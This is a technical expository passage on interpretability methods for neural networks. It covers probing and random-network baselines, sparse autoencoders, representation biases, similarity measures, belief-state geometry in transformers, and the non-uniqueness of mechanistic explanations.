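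Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure that captures this difference. A researcher first chooses a family V of permitted predictors, for instance all linear probes. Let f[z](y) be the probability that a predictor f gives to the outcome y when it sees the representation z. The uncertainty that remains for this family is the lowest average loss that any of its members can reach:

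H_V(Y | Z) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[z](y)

The *usable information* is the amount by which seeing Z lowers this loss, compared with seeing nothing (∅):

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | Z)

For linear probes, (a, b) contains 1 − 1 = 0 usable bits about the risk and (a, r) contains 1 − 0 = 1. If V includes every possible predictor, usable information is the same as mutual information. If V includes only linear predictions of a number, with errors of a fixed spread, usable information reduces to R², the share of variance explained, multiplied by the variance. The input recoverability that Spiridonov and colleagues measured with linear decoders is a quantity of this kind.

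Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase when someone processes the data. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with RSA. Decrypting it adds no mutual information, but makes it much easier to tell what the message is about. A neural network layer can likewise make information easier to use, even though it can't add any. Researchers can also estimate usable information from a limited sample, with a known margin of error, if V is simple enough, whereas mutual information is hard to estimate for large layers.

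The drawback is that the result depends on V. Researchers have long disagreed about how powerful a probe should be. Some want the simplest probe, so that a success reflects the representation and not the probe's own computation. Others want the most powerful one, because a weak probe underestimates the information in the representation. If the question is what the network could use, a sensible choice for V is the set of functions its remaining layers could compute. But this doesn't show which function they do compute, as in the small network, where unit B has exactly as much usable information as unit A.

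### Probes on networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 a group of neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran an analysis that was standard at the time. The analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations. The group had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to match by chance.

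*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar demonstration with BERT, a language model from Google. The experimenters replaced its weights with random numbers, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged the activations over each sentence. Several components of these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual significance threshold. A correction for the number of tests would probably have removed these weak correlations. But a probe trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment with some success, which multiple testing doesn't explain.

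A probe can decode a review's sentiment from a random network that has learned nothing about sentiment, because the network's activations still depend on its input. Different words produce different activations, and random layers preserve many of these differences, so the probe can learn which patterns go with positive reviews.

The paper therefore recommends comparing a trained network with many random ones instead of comparing a probe with guessing. If B is the number of random networks, the p-value is

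p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the p-value can't be lower than 1/101, or about 0.01. In a larger test on 1,000 review sentences, probes on every layer of the real BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random versions. When the probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it is already in the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a language model starts with to represent each token, and remains after passing through random layers.

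A third test used place names. A linear probe on the embeddings of a small language model, Pythia-160m, explained about 45% of the variance in the places' latitude and longitude. When the embeddings were passed through a stack of random layers, this dropped to about 38% after the last layer. The probe explained more variance with trained layers than with random ones, and the difference was clear by the end of the network. Training had therefore added something to the network's map of places, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

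These comparisons separate what a network learned from what was already in its input, but they don't show whether the network uses either. A network may learn a feature for one purpose and ignore it for another, and it may rely heavily on a feature that was easy to read before training.

### Interpretable features in random transformers

A probe tests for a property that the researcher has chosen in advance, whereas *sparse autoencoders* let researchers search without choosing one first. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a much longer list of numbers, called *latents*, only a few of which can be nonzero at a time. Researchers hope that each latent will stand for one recognisable concept. Because there are tens of thousands of latents, a language model usually writes the descriptions of what they stand for. Researchers often grade a description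 by marking words in some texts and having a language model judge, from the description alone, whether those are the words that activated the latent.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the original models and on several random versions. In one version, they replaced each set of weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and in another they did the same but kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they ran the trained model on fresh noise for every token, so that a repeated word had a different input each time.

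The descriptions of the control's latents scored close to chance. The random models' scores were often close to those of the trained models, especially at the largest size. A high average score therefore does not prove that the latents correspond to anything the model has learned.

The latents of the trained and random models still differed. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. A latent that responds only to "sugar" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it tended to stay low. Their latents mostly detected single words, which makes the latents easy to describe and so gives them good scores.

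One possible reason is that language is already sparse, since a text is about only a few of all possible subjects. Suppose an activation pattern x is a sum of a few directions from a long list D, so that x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. A random layer that multiplies x by W produces Wx = (WD)z, which is a sum of a few directions from the list WD. The autoencoder would then find sparse structure that was already in the text. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make their input sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

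They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. Earlier researchers had found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess games than from random networks. Useful chess concepts need not be rare in the way words are, so random layers may have less structure already in the input to pass on.

### Control tasks and deleted features

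In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed *control tasks*. They gave each word a random label, kept that label wherever the word occurred, and trained a probe to predict the labels. No language model has learned these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing them. A probe is informative to the extent that it predicts the real property better than the random labels.

Control tasks can't show whether the network uses the property. To test this, Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced *amnesic probing* in 2021. They trained a linear probe, removed the direction it relied on from the activations, and repeated this until no linear probe could find the property. Then they ran the rest of the model on the altered activations and measured how much worse it predicted words. A probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much removing that property worsened the predictions.

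Deleting a property this way has its own weaknesses. A linear probe can't find the property in the layer that stores the two genes as (a, b), so the procedure would delete nothing, even though a later layer could still combine the genes and use the result. A deleted direction may also have carried something else the network uses, in which case the damage is only weak evidence that the network uses the property.

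Later researchers limited the complexity of probes or compared their results with those from random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a wider range of comparisons, such as randomizing a single block of layers or using copies of the network from midway through training. These comparisons test for different causes. Randomizing one block, for example, shows whether that block's learned weights are responsible for a result. The comparisons are part of the paper's broader proposal to treat explanations as simplified stand-in models fitted to a stated set of questions.

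### Features that are used but hard to see

A feature can be read from a random network's representation even though the network never learned it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) studied the opposite error, in which researchers overlook a feature that the network computes perfectly.

They trained a four-layer network on lists of 32 ones and zeros. It had two separate outputs. The easy one had to repeat a single entry of the list, and the hard one had to report whether the sum of four other entries was odd:

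easy = A
hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The remaining 27 entries were irrelevant. The two features were statistically independent and equally common, and training continued until the network got both right on new lists. The researchers examined the last hidden layer, just before the outputs. From that layer on, the network does the same thing with both features, because each output is a single linear classification.

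They measured how strongly the layer represented a feature by predicting all the layer's activations from the value of that feature alone and calculating the share of the variance explained.

*Representation biases*, an essay by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) on what the experiments mean for neuroscience, reports that the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. When the researchers plotted the two directions in which the activations varied most, the inputs fell into two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. The hard feature had no visible influence on the plot. Anyone who looked only at this plot would conclude that the network computes only the easy feature.

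A feature's variance is a poor guide to how much the network uses it, because the next layer can rescale it. Suppose the easy feature moves the activations between −3 and +3 in one direction, and the hard feature moves them between −1 and +1 in another, so the easy feature has nine times the variance. If the hard output has a weight of 3 and the easy output a weight of 1, both outputs are still −3 or +3, and the network predicts both with equal confidence.

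Lampinen and colleagues confirmed by intervention that the network used both features. For each feature, they took the difference between the average activations with and without it, then added or subtracted multiples of this difference. They could flip the network's answer about the easy feature for every input without changing any answer about the hard one. They could also do the reverse, as long as the change was not extremely large. Flipping the answer about the hard feature took a much smaller change, as we would expect from the example with the weights.

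Comparing the trained network with random ones would have been misleading here. A linear probe can read the easy feature from the same layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, so training made the feature almost no easier to decode. But the trained network's behaviour depends on that feature and one other.

### Why simple features dominate

Part of the reason is the order of learning. The network learns the easy feature almost immediately, and the variance due to that feature keeps growing while the network learns the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap shrank but didn't close.

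The other part is that a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways. To detect whether exactly one of two genes is active, it could check for "a but not b" and for "b but not a", or it could check for "a or b" and rule out "a and b". These methods leave different patterns in the activations, and the final answer accounts for only some of the variance they produce. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also counted the variance explained by all combinations of the four relevant entries. With this correction, and with the hard feature trained first, the gap disappeared and in some cases reversed slightly. The correction requires already knowing which entries the hard feature depends on.

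Features that occurred in 10% of the training examples also took up less variance than equally difficult features that occurred in half. In transformers that output several features one after another, the earlier ones usually took up more variance. The original experiments include exceptions to these biases, which the 2025 essay calls fairly general. Image networks usually favoured colour, the easiest feature to learn, but *residual networks*, whose layers add their results to their input, favoured shape in one task. A common training method combined with moderate dropout produced a slight preference for hard features by the end of training. It is safer to conclude that a feature's variance depends on many things besides its role than that simple features always take up more.

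### Comparing networks with each other and with brains

Variance also affects how researchers compare two systems. In *representational similarity analysis*, or RSA, they record how far apart the representations of every pair of inputs are in each system, then check whether both systems rank the pairs in the same order. Suppose one network computes both features, with the strengths from the example above, while two others compute only one each. With one input for each of the four combinations of features, there are six pairs, two for each row of this table:

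| The two inputs differ in | Distance, both tasks | Distance, easy task only | Distance, hard task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| the easy feature | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| the hard feature | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| both features | 6.3 | 6 | 2 |

The two-task network has a rank correlation of 0.87 with the easy-task network and 0 with the hard-task network. If both features were equally strong, each correlation would be 0.5. RSA would therefore suggest that the two-task network has nothing in common with the hard-task network, even though it performs that network's entire task perfectly.

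Lampinen and colleagues show the same pattern in real networks. Networks trained on both an easy task and a hard one looked very similar to those trained only on the easy task and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Even networks trained on the same hard task did not look particularly similar to each other. When the researchers gave networks several tasks of each kind, those with hard tasks sometimes resembled networks doing easier tasks with the same inputs more than they resembled other networks doing the same hard tasks.

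Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, offer definitions that help to sort this out. Two representations Z₁ and Z₂ are *functionally similar* for a target Y if neither contains information about Y that the other lacks:

I(Z₂;Y | Z₁) = I(Z₁;Y | Z₂) = 0

Two networks are *representationally similar* if they are functionally similar when Y is the complete input. Representational similarity guarantees functional similarity for everything that can be computed from the input. But networks that are functionally similar for a particular task may not be representationally similar, because they may discard different details that are irrelevant to it. By these definitions, two networks that solve the same hard task perfectly are functionally similar for that task, however different their activations look.

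Researchers can test for functional similarity by *stitching*, feeding one network's activations through a small trained converter into the later layers of another. If the combined network performs as well as the second one did alone, the first network's activations contain what those later layers need. Almudévar and Ortega show that the test has to work in both directions. A layer's input can always replace its output, because the layer itself can serve as the converter, but the output can't replace the input if the layer has discarded information.

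The result again depends on which converters are allowed. No linear converter can turn (a, b) into (a, r), but a small nonlinear network can do so without error. The same two representations may therefore count as different or as equivalent. Stitching improves on RSA by measuring performance instead of distance, but it still shows only what another network could do with the activations. The second network's later layers may use a feature that the first network ignores.

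Neuroscientists often use similar methods to compare AI models with brains. Lampinen and colleagues point out that models with quite different designs match brain recordings about equally well, and suggest that simple features, which every model learns, may dominate all the comparisons. They also question the *noise ceiling*, which treats one person's brain activity as the best possible predictor of another's. If two people compute something important in incompatible formats, neither brain will predict that part of the other's activity, so a model could reach the ceiling without computing it. These are possible errors in neuroscience, since nobody has yet shown that brains favour simple features in the way these small networks do.

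### Computing on encrypted data

*Homomorphic encryption* allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, which shows that a system can in principle compute with values that are hard to read from its representations. RSA can do this for multiplication. With a toy key, it encrypts a number m as the remainder of m³ after division by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 31. A computer given only the encrypted numbers can multiply 8 by 31 and take the remainder, which is 17. This is the encrypted form of 8, the product of 2 and 4. Other schemes allow both addition and multiplication, and therefore any calculation made up of these steps.

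Lampinen and colleagues conclude that a computation does not require readable representations, because a system can calculate correctly at every step even if no simple probe could read any of its intermediate results. They add that such calculations are too slow for many practical purposes, and that similar pressures for efficiency may push brains and neural networks towards simpler formats.

The argument shows that encryption is possible, but there is no evidence that ordinary training produces anything like it. The argument is also weaker near the end of a network. If a network classifies accurately by applying a linear function to its last hidden layer, a linear probe on that layer can be just as accurate. Only earlier layers could encrypt what they compute. Even there, a researcher can do an interchange intervention without decrypting anything. If a network stored the sum of two numbers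 in encrypted form, the researcher could still copy the encrypted pattern from one input to another and check whether the output changed as predicted, although it would be difficult to find where the pattern is stored.

### What would settle whether a feature is used

Lampinen and colleagues still see a point in studying representations. The easy features that standard methods find do play a causal role, and the two-task network resembles the easy-task network because the two share one computation. They think the risk is incomplete understanding, because researchers may keep studying the features that give the clearest signals, which may also be the simplest to interpret.

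Better measures of similarity will not easily solve this. A measure that ignored variance would give too much weight to noise. In the network with two outputs, for example, only two directions in the last hidden layer affect behaviour. Interventions give firmer evidence, but researchers usually choose what to intervene on using the same methods that miss weak features. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend describing a system's behaviour as fully as possible. In their experiment, someone who had found only the easy feature would notice that it explains none of the second output's answers, and would know to keep looking.

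For a single feature that someone has already found, the evidence can be more decisive. If researchers shift the activations in the hospital network's second layer along the smoking probe's direction and the score changes by the predicted amount, they still have to rule out that they only changed what the layer stores about bronchitis. They could do this with pairs of patients who have the same entry for bronchitis but differ in other signs of smoking, such as a prescription for nicotine patches. If copying the activations along this direction from one patient to the other changes the score, bronchitis alone can't explain the change.

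A positive result can still mislead if the intervention produces activations that no real patient's data would cause. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites experiments in which an intervention had an effect only because it activated a pathway the network didn't normally use. Researchers can reduce this risk by inserting activations the network produced for other patients instead of arbitrary numbers.

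Researchers have to interpret negative results even more carefully. Suppose the small network from the beginning gave a high score whenever A or B was 1. Setting either unit to 0 for a patient with high blood sugar would change nothing, because the other would still be 1, and a researcher might conclude that the network uses neither. Setting A to 1 for a patient with normal blood sugar would raise the score, showing that the network does use A. Researchers therefore have to insert a feature as well as remove it, and remove its likely substitutes at the same time. Even then, they can only say that the network didn't use the feature on the inputs they tried and in the formats they knew how to change. The test is more precise when a theory specifies in advance what value the feature should have for every input, as it does for belief states, which researchers can patch from one input into another.

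## Belief states as sufficient statistics that can be tested by intervention

The statistical view is best suited to settings where researchers write the program that generates a network's training data. Nobody knows the minimal sufficient statistic for the hospital's records, but when researchers have written the program, they can calculate which sufficient statistic a good predictor has to keep. They can then look for it in the trained network and overwrite it to see whether the output changes as calculated.

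### Keeping track of a hidden state

Suppose a nurse records every hour whether a patient has a fever. The fever depends on an infection that the nurse can't observe, which is either active or dormant. Each hour, the infection stays in the same state with probability 0.9. The patient has a fever in 80% of the hours when the infection is active and in 30% of those when it is dormant. This is a *hidden Markov model*, in which the next hidden state depends only on the present one and chance, and the visible symbol depends on the hidden state.

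A *belief state* is the probability distribution over the hidden states, given everything observed so far. Here it comes down to a single number b, the probability that the infection is active. At first b is 0.5. If the patient has a fever, Bayes' rule raises it to

0.5·0.8 / (0.5·0.8 + 0.5·0.3) = 0.727

The infection may change before the next reading, so the probability for the next hour is

0.727·0.9 + 0.273·0.1 = 0.682

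The nurse can repeat these two steps every hour, and she needs only her latest belief and the new reading.

| Readings so far | Probability that the infection is active next hour | Probability of a fever next hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| Fever | 0.682 | 0.641 |
| Fever, fever | 0.781 | 0.690 |
| Fever, no fever | 0.404 | 0.502 |
| No fever, fever | 0.505 | 0.553 |

Unlike the number of heads for a bent coin, the number of fevers isn't a sufficient statistic here, because a recent fever is better evidence about the present than an earlier one.

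With more hidden states, the belief is a list of probabilities η, and one formula covers both steps:

η′ = η·T(x) / (sum of the entries of η·T(x))

T(x) is a table that gives, for each pair of hidden states, the probability of moving from the first to the second while producing the symbol x. For a fever, η·T(x) is (0.375, 0.175). These entries sum to 0.55, the probability of the fever, and dividing the first entry by this sum gives 0.682 again.

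### When a belief is minimal

If the nurse knew the hidden state, the earlier readings would tell her nothing more about the future. Since she has only probabilities for it, her forecast is

P(future | readings) = b·P(future | active) + (1 − b)·P(future | dormant)

The readings affect this forecast only through b, so the belief is sufficient for predicting the whole future, including the number of fevers next week. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state by this property, but the full list of readings would also meet that definition.

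A belief is also minimal if different beliefs always lead to different forecasts. This holds for the nurse, because the probability of a fever in the next hour is 0.3 + 0.5b. It can fail if the model has superfluous states. For example, someone could describe a fair coin with two hidden states, "last toss heads" and "last toss tails". A belief about these would record the last toss, which doesn't help predict the next one. Without such redundancy, beliefs group histories in the same way as the causal states that Shalizi and Crutchfield identified with Salmon's partition.

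Predicting only the next symbol can require less than the full belief. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a source that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point and sees 01 knows that the random bit comes next. Someone who sees 10 can't tell whether the source will produce its fixed 0 or its fixed 1 next. The next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both cases, but the one following it is certain to be 0 if the reader saw 01, and is 1 with probability 0.75 if the reader saw 10.

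A network that kept only the next-symbol probabilities would confuse these two situations and make worse predictions one step later. A *recurrent network*, which passes a single internal state from step to step, therefore needs the full belief to predict optimally. A transformer can reread all the earlier symbols at every step, so the same argument doesn't strictly apply. Shai and colleagues still hypothesized that transformers keep the full belief somewhere in their layers.

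### A fractal calculated in advance

Their main test used the Mess3 source, which has three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C. Each state favours one symbol. A belief about which state the source is in can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Reading an A moves every possible belief towards one corner, so it maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted one. Each further symbol shrinks and distorts the result again, and the beliefs for all possible sequences form a fractal that researchers can draw before training a network.

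Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 and recorded its *residual stream*, a list of numbers at each position, to which every layer adds its output. They used linear regression to find the plane in the 64-dimensional activations that best matched the beliefs. The points in that plane reproduced the fractal. It emerged gradually during training and still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the sequences and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce fractals from arbitrary activations.

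The Mess3 result is less surprising than it looks, because this source's next-symbol probabilities determine the belief, so any network that predicts well has to carry the same information close to its output. A second source can distinguish a network that represents beliefs from one that represents only next-symbol probabilities. It repeatedly produces two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. After the first bit of a triple, the next symbol is random whatever that bit was, but the third bit depends on it. The source leads to 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same next-symbol probabilities. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs well (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-symbol probabilities poorly (R² = 0.31).

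However, the researchers could not recover these beliefs from any single layer, only from all the layers together. The theory specifies which statistic to look for but not where to find it. It also doesn't guarantee that the network represents the beliefs linearly, since a hand-built transformer predicts the same source perfectly without doing so. Shai and colleagues say they had not tested whether the network updates its beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule.

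### Replacing one belief and keeping the other

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, intervened on such beliefs. They connected two random sources in a loop, so that each one's symbol influenced what the other did next. One source was a variant of Mess3, and the other had two hidden states. A four-layer transformer learned to predict the pairs of symbols.

Ehrlich and colleagues prove that an observer can keep a separate belief about each of the two sources instead of a probability for every combination of their hidden states. This works if the two beliefs start out independent, because they then stay independent as long as the observer sees every symbol the sources exchange. In this experiment, the combined belief needs 11 numbers, while the separate beliefs need five in total. The belief about the first source takes two, and the belief about the second takes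 three because it also covers that source's latest symbol.

The researchers fitted a linear map from the last layer's activations to the beliefs, using 80% of the sequences. On the other 20%, the map recovered both beliefs with an R² of at least 0.992. This is only partly evidence of learning, because when they swapped the roles of the two sources, R² was already at least 0.83 before any training. Similarly, a probe could read sentiment from a randomly initialized BERT. With the roles swapped, training reduced the unexplained share of the variance from at most 17% to at most 0.2%.

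For the intervention, which they call *belief patching*, they first described how the activations h depend on the two beliefs:

h ≈ c + E₁b₁ + E₂b₂

They then took a belief b₁′ from another sequence and wrote it into the activations, leaving the second belief alone:

h ← h + E₁(b₁′ − b₁)

If the network uses the beliefs as the theory assumes, its output should become the prediction that follows from b₁′ and b₂ together, even if no real sequence leads to that combination. The patch closed about 98% of the gap between the original output and the calculated one, as measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Replacing only part of the belief produced intermediate predictions that were also close to the calculated values. This would be surprising if the network had only memorized sequences.

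The result depended on estimating E₁ and E₂ by predicting the activations from the beliefs. They could not simply run the probes in reverse to find which directions to edit, because the probes sometimes relied on directions that correlated with the belief but had little effect on the output.

The experiment shows less than one might infer from the 98%, because the patch went into the last layer, after which the network only rescales the activations and maps them linearly to scores. The patch therefore shows that the output depends on the encoded beliefs in the right way, but not that earlier layers use one belief to calculate the next. It is also less surprising that the two beliefs are separate there. The probability of a pair of symbols is a product of one factor for each belief, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so accurate scores already consist of two separate contributions.

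Patching failed in the two loops that contained a third kind of source. In one loop, it closed 74% of the gap for one belief and 90% for the other. In the other loop, the figures were 69% and −41%, so the second patch moved the output away from the target. Adjusting the edit so that it didn't disturb the other belief's encoding raised the −41% only to 14%. These networks also predicted almost as well as possible, so good prediction evidently doesn't guarantee that researchers can steer the beliefs this way. Ehrlich and colleagues found that overlap between the two encodings didn't explain the failures, and they don't know the cause.

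### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

Even a perfect patching result would not show how the network computes the belief. Bayes' rule computes each belief from the previous one. An attention layer instead handles all positions at once, adding up weighted contributions from earlier symbols. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out the best possible belief under this restriction and compared it with one-layer transformers trained on Mess3.

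Their answer treats each symbol as if it were the only evidence, works out how much it would shift the belief about the present state, and adds up the shifts:

belief ≈ π + Σ [ P(present state | this symbol alone) − π ]

Here π is the belief before any symbols, one third for each state. In one version of Mess3, the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.7 and produces its favoured symbol with probability 0.6. An A on its own immediately raises the probability of the first state by 0.27. Because the state may then change, each step multiplies this shift by 0.55, so it falls to 0.15 after one step and 0.08 after two.

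| Sequence | Sum of separate shifts | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.35, 0.53, 0.13 | 0.32, 0.51, 0.17 |
| A long run of As | 0.93, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.82, 0.09, 0.09 |

The sum goes too far after many As because each one adds the same shift, however confident the belief already is.

Piotrowski and colleagues found this pattern in the trained network. Its attention to earlier symbols fell by about the predicted factor per step and hardly depended on which symbols they were. The vectors that the attention layer added pointed towards the three corners of a triangle. After the attention layer, the activations formed the fractal calculated from the sum, and the next layer, made of simple units, transformed it into the one calculated from Bayes' rule.

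The theory also predicts when this mechanism will fail. If the hidden state changes at every step, an A one step ago is evidence against the first state now, and an A two steps ago is evidence for it. The shifts then alternate in sign, but attention weights can't be negative. A transformer with one *attention head* (one set of attention weights) should therefore fail, while two heads could handle the positive and negative shifts separately. In the experiments, transformers with one head predicted worse and formed an incomplete triangle, and those with two heads recovered the calculated shape. The theory explains, in Woodward's sense, how the result depends on the architecture.

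The account is incomplete. Piotrowski and colleagues describe what the simple units do to the fractal but not how. The internal vectors for symbols in the first two positions also pointed in the opposite direction from the one predicted, and the researchers don't know why. But they did use the sufficient statistic to find a mechanism.

### When the network keeps something else

Networks don't always learn the statistic that optimal prediction requires. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined the outputs of five sources into a single symbol, which hid the number of sources. A combined belief about all five would vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would vary in only ten. After training on independent sources, 95% of the variance in the activations lay in 11 dimensions. This comes close to what Räz expected of layers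 in general, although the remaining 5% may also matter, like the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' networks.

The researchers then replaced a fraction of the symbols with random ones. A genuine symbol gives information about all five sources and a random one about none, but an observer can't tell which is which. Beliefs about the five sources therefore become linked, and storing them separately loses information. The networks still went through an early stage with about ten dimensions. They expanded later, mainly when there was a lot of noise, and recovered the lost information. For part of their training, the networks were biased toward separate representations even though these made their predictions less accurate. A theory of optimal statistics alone wouldn't predict this bias.

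The required statistic also depends on what the network observes. In another experiment, Ehrlich and colleagues hid the symbols of one of two sources. The best predictor then needed about 22 dimensions instead of eight, because it could no longer represent the two beliefs separately. The trained networks also used more dimensions in all ten comparisons, going from 16 to about 27 on average. In both conditions they used more dimensions than the minimal statistic needs.

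*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) distinguishes the information needed to predict the whole future from the information needed to predict the next step. The researchers trained networks on random walks across a grid that had to end at a fixed point after 20 steps. The walker's position and the number of steps taken are sufficient for predicting the whole future, but predicting only the next step requires less information. For example, if the walk has to return to its starting point, a walker five squares to the east with 15 steps left and a walker four squares to the east with 12 steps left both go west next with probability 0.44. Their probabilities for the other three directions also match.

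In the transformers, the activations immediately after the attention layer contained the position and the time. These activations were very similar across networks trained on walks with different endpoints or with obstacles. The later layers turned them into probabilities for the next step, which differed between these versions of the task. The same network thus held different sufficient statistics at different layers. Recurrent networks trained on the same walks predicted equally well but showed no separate stage for position and time. A researcher who knows only the data source can't tell which layers will contain the statistic, or whether it will be readable from any single layer.

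### Text from an unknown source

All of these networks are small, and their makers knew exactly what process generated the data. Shai and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a hidden Markov model can describe any text if it may have infinitely many states. This makes the theory general but removes most of its testable content. Nobody can list the hidden states behind English prose, so researchers can't calculate the shape to look for, as they can with the triangle for Mess3. The belief would also have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a language model could store only a compressed version, and the theory doesn't yet specify what the model would leave out.

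The results on separate beliefs offer some hope. If a text's topic and grammatical structure were nearly independent, for example, a model could track each in a few dimensions. But in the experiment with hidden symbols, hiding one source was enough to entangle the beliefs. Much of what influences a writer never appears in the text, so beliefs about real text may be entangled too.

Board games lie between these extremes. In Othello the board is fully visible, so the current position serves as the belief state, and researchers know it without modelling the players. Researchers found a representation of the board position in a network trained only on lists of moves, and they could change the network's predictions by editing it.

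For ordinary text, researchers don't know in advance which belief geometry to look for. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched language models for groups of latents whose activity fills a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions. Latents can also fill a triangle without representing a mixture of hidden states, if each one responds to a different range of a single underlying quantity. In that case, the best single latent should predict as well as the position within the triangle. Only one of the groups examined had support from both prediction and intervention, and the paper calls its findings preliminary.

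Researchers could also plant a known hidden state in otherwise ordinary text. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) does this by pushing a language model's activations in one of eight unrelated directions as it writes. A hidden Markov chain that the researchers designed determines when the direction switches. They can then calculate the correct belief about the current direction at every word and check whether a model reading the text tracks it. Success would show that a model can track a hidden state through realistic text, but the state would still be one the researchers chose.

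*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) claims that such geometry also forms while a large language model reads its prompt. But even a clear belief geometry wouldn't be enough to identify the process that produced a text. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any two streams of symbols, whatever produced them, could have come from two sources in a loop. There can also be several ways to divide the same data between two such sources, and the researchers don't know which one a transformer would favour.

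## Whether a mechanistic explanation is unique and complete

Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if enough data would determine its value. A mechanistic explanation is identifiable if the available evidence singles it out from the other candidates, and many explanations are not identifiable even for tiny networks.

Take the disease risk that is high when exactly one of two genes is active. Suppose two units late in a network have the following activations, and the network reports a high risk when they add up to 3 or more:

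| Active genes | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| only a | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| only b | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One researcher counts a unit as "on" if its activation is at least 1. Unit 1 then detects that at least one gene is active, unit 2 detects that they are not both active, and the network requires both conditions. Another researcher counts a unit as "on" only at 2. Unit 1 then detects "a but not b", unit 2 detects "b but not a", and the network requires only one of these conditions. Both accounts fit every activation and output, but they describe different algorithms.

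### Counting the explanations that fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such rivals in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and had learned the function from the gene example, known as XOR. They found 85 circuits in it that still computed XOR perfectly when they removed the rest of the network. For each circuit, they listed every consistent way to read its units as logic gates. They found an average of 536 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations of the same network.

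They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and using interchange interventions to find units that might carry it out. They tried two algorithms on this network, and both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to align an algorithm with the network rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had only one alignment. The circuit counts are underestimates, because the search covered only circuits that left out a sizeable part of the network.

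In another respect these numbers make the problem look worse than it is, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count as two explanations, and so do two copies of one algorithm in different units. A doctor who wants to know how the network combines the genes wouldn't care about most of these differences, but she would care which algorithm the network uses, and the evidence didn't settle that either.

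The number of explanations fell as a network had to compute more functions at once, up to about four, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. Networks that do many things may therefore have fewer explanations. However, Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. An exhaustive search is impossible in a language model, so nobody knows how many explanations would fit one.

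### Ambiguous evidence and redundant causes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates two sources of this ambiguity. *Underspecification* occurs when the data are too limited to distinguish between different explanations of the network. It mainly affects methods that only observe the network, such as probes. *Overdetermination* occurs when the network contains several pathways that could each produce the behaviour on their own. It mainly affects methods that intervene by removing parts of the network.

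The hospital network gives a high score if either the laboratory's or the doctor's blood sugar entry is high. The entries agree in every record, so the score is overdetermined. A circuit with only the laboratory unit gives the right score for every patient, and so does a circuit with only the doctor's unit. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because these two are equally small, and it rules out the correct account, which includes both units. No other general preference can choose between the two circuits either, because the network would be the same if the two units changed places.

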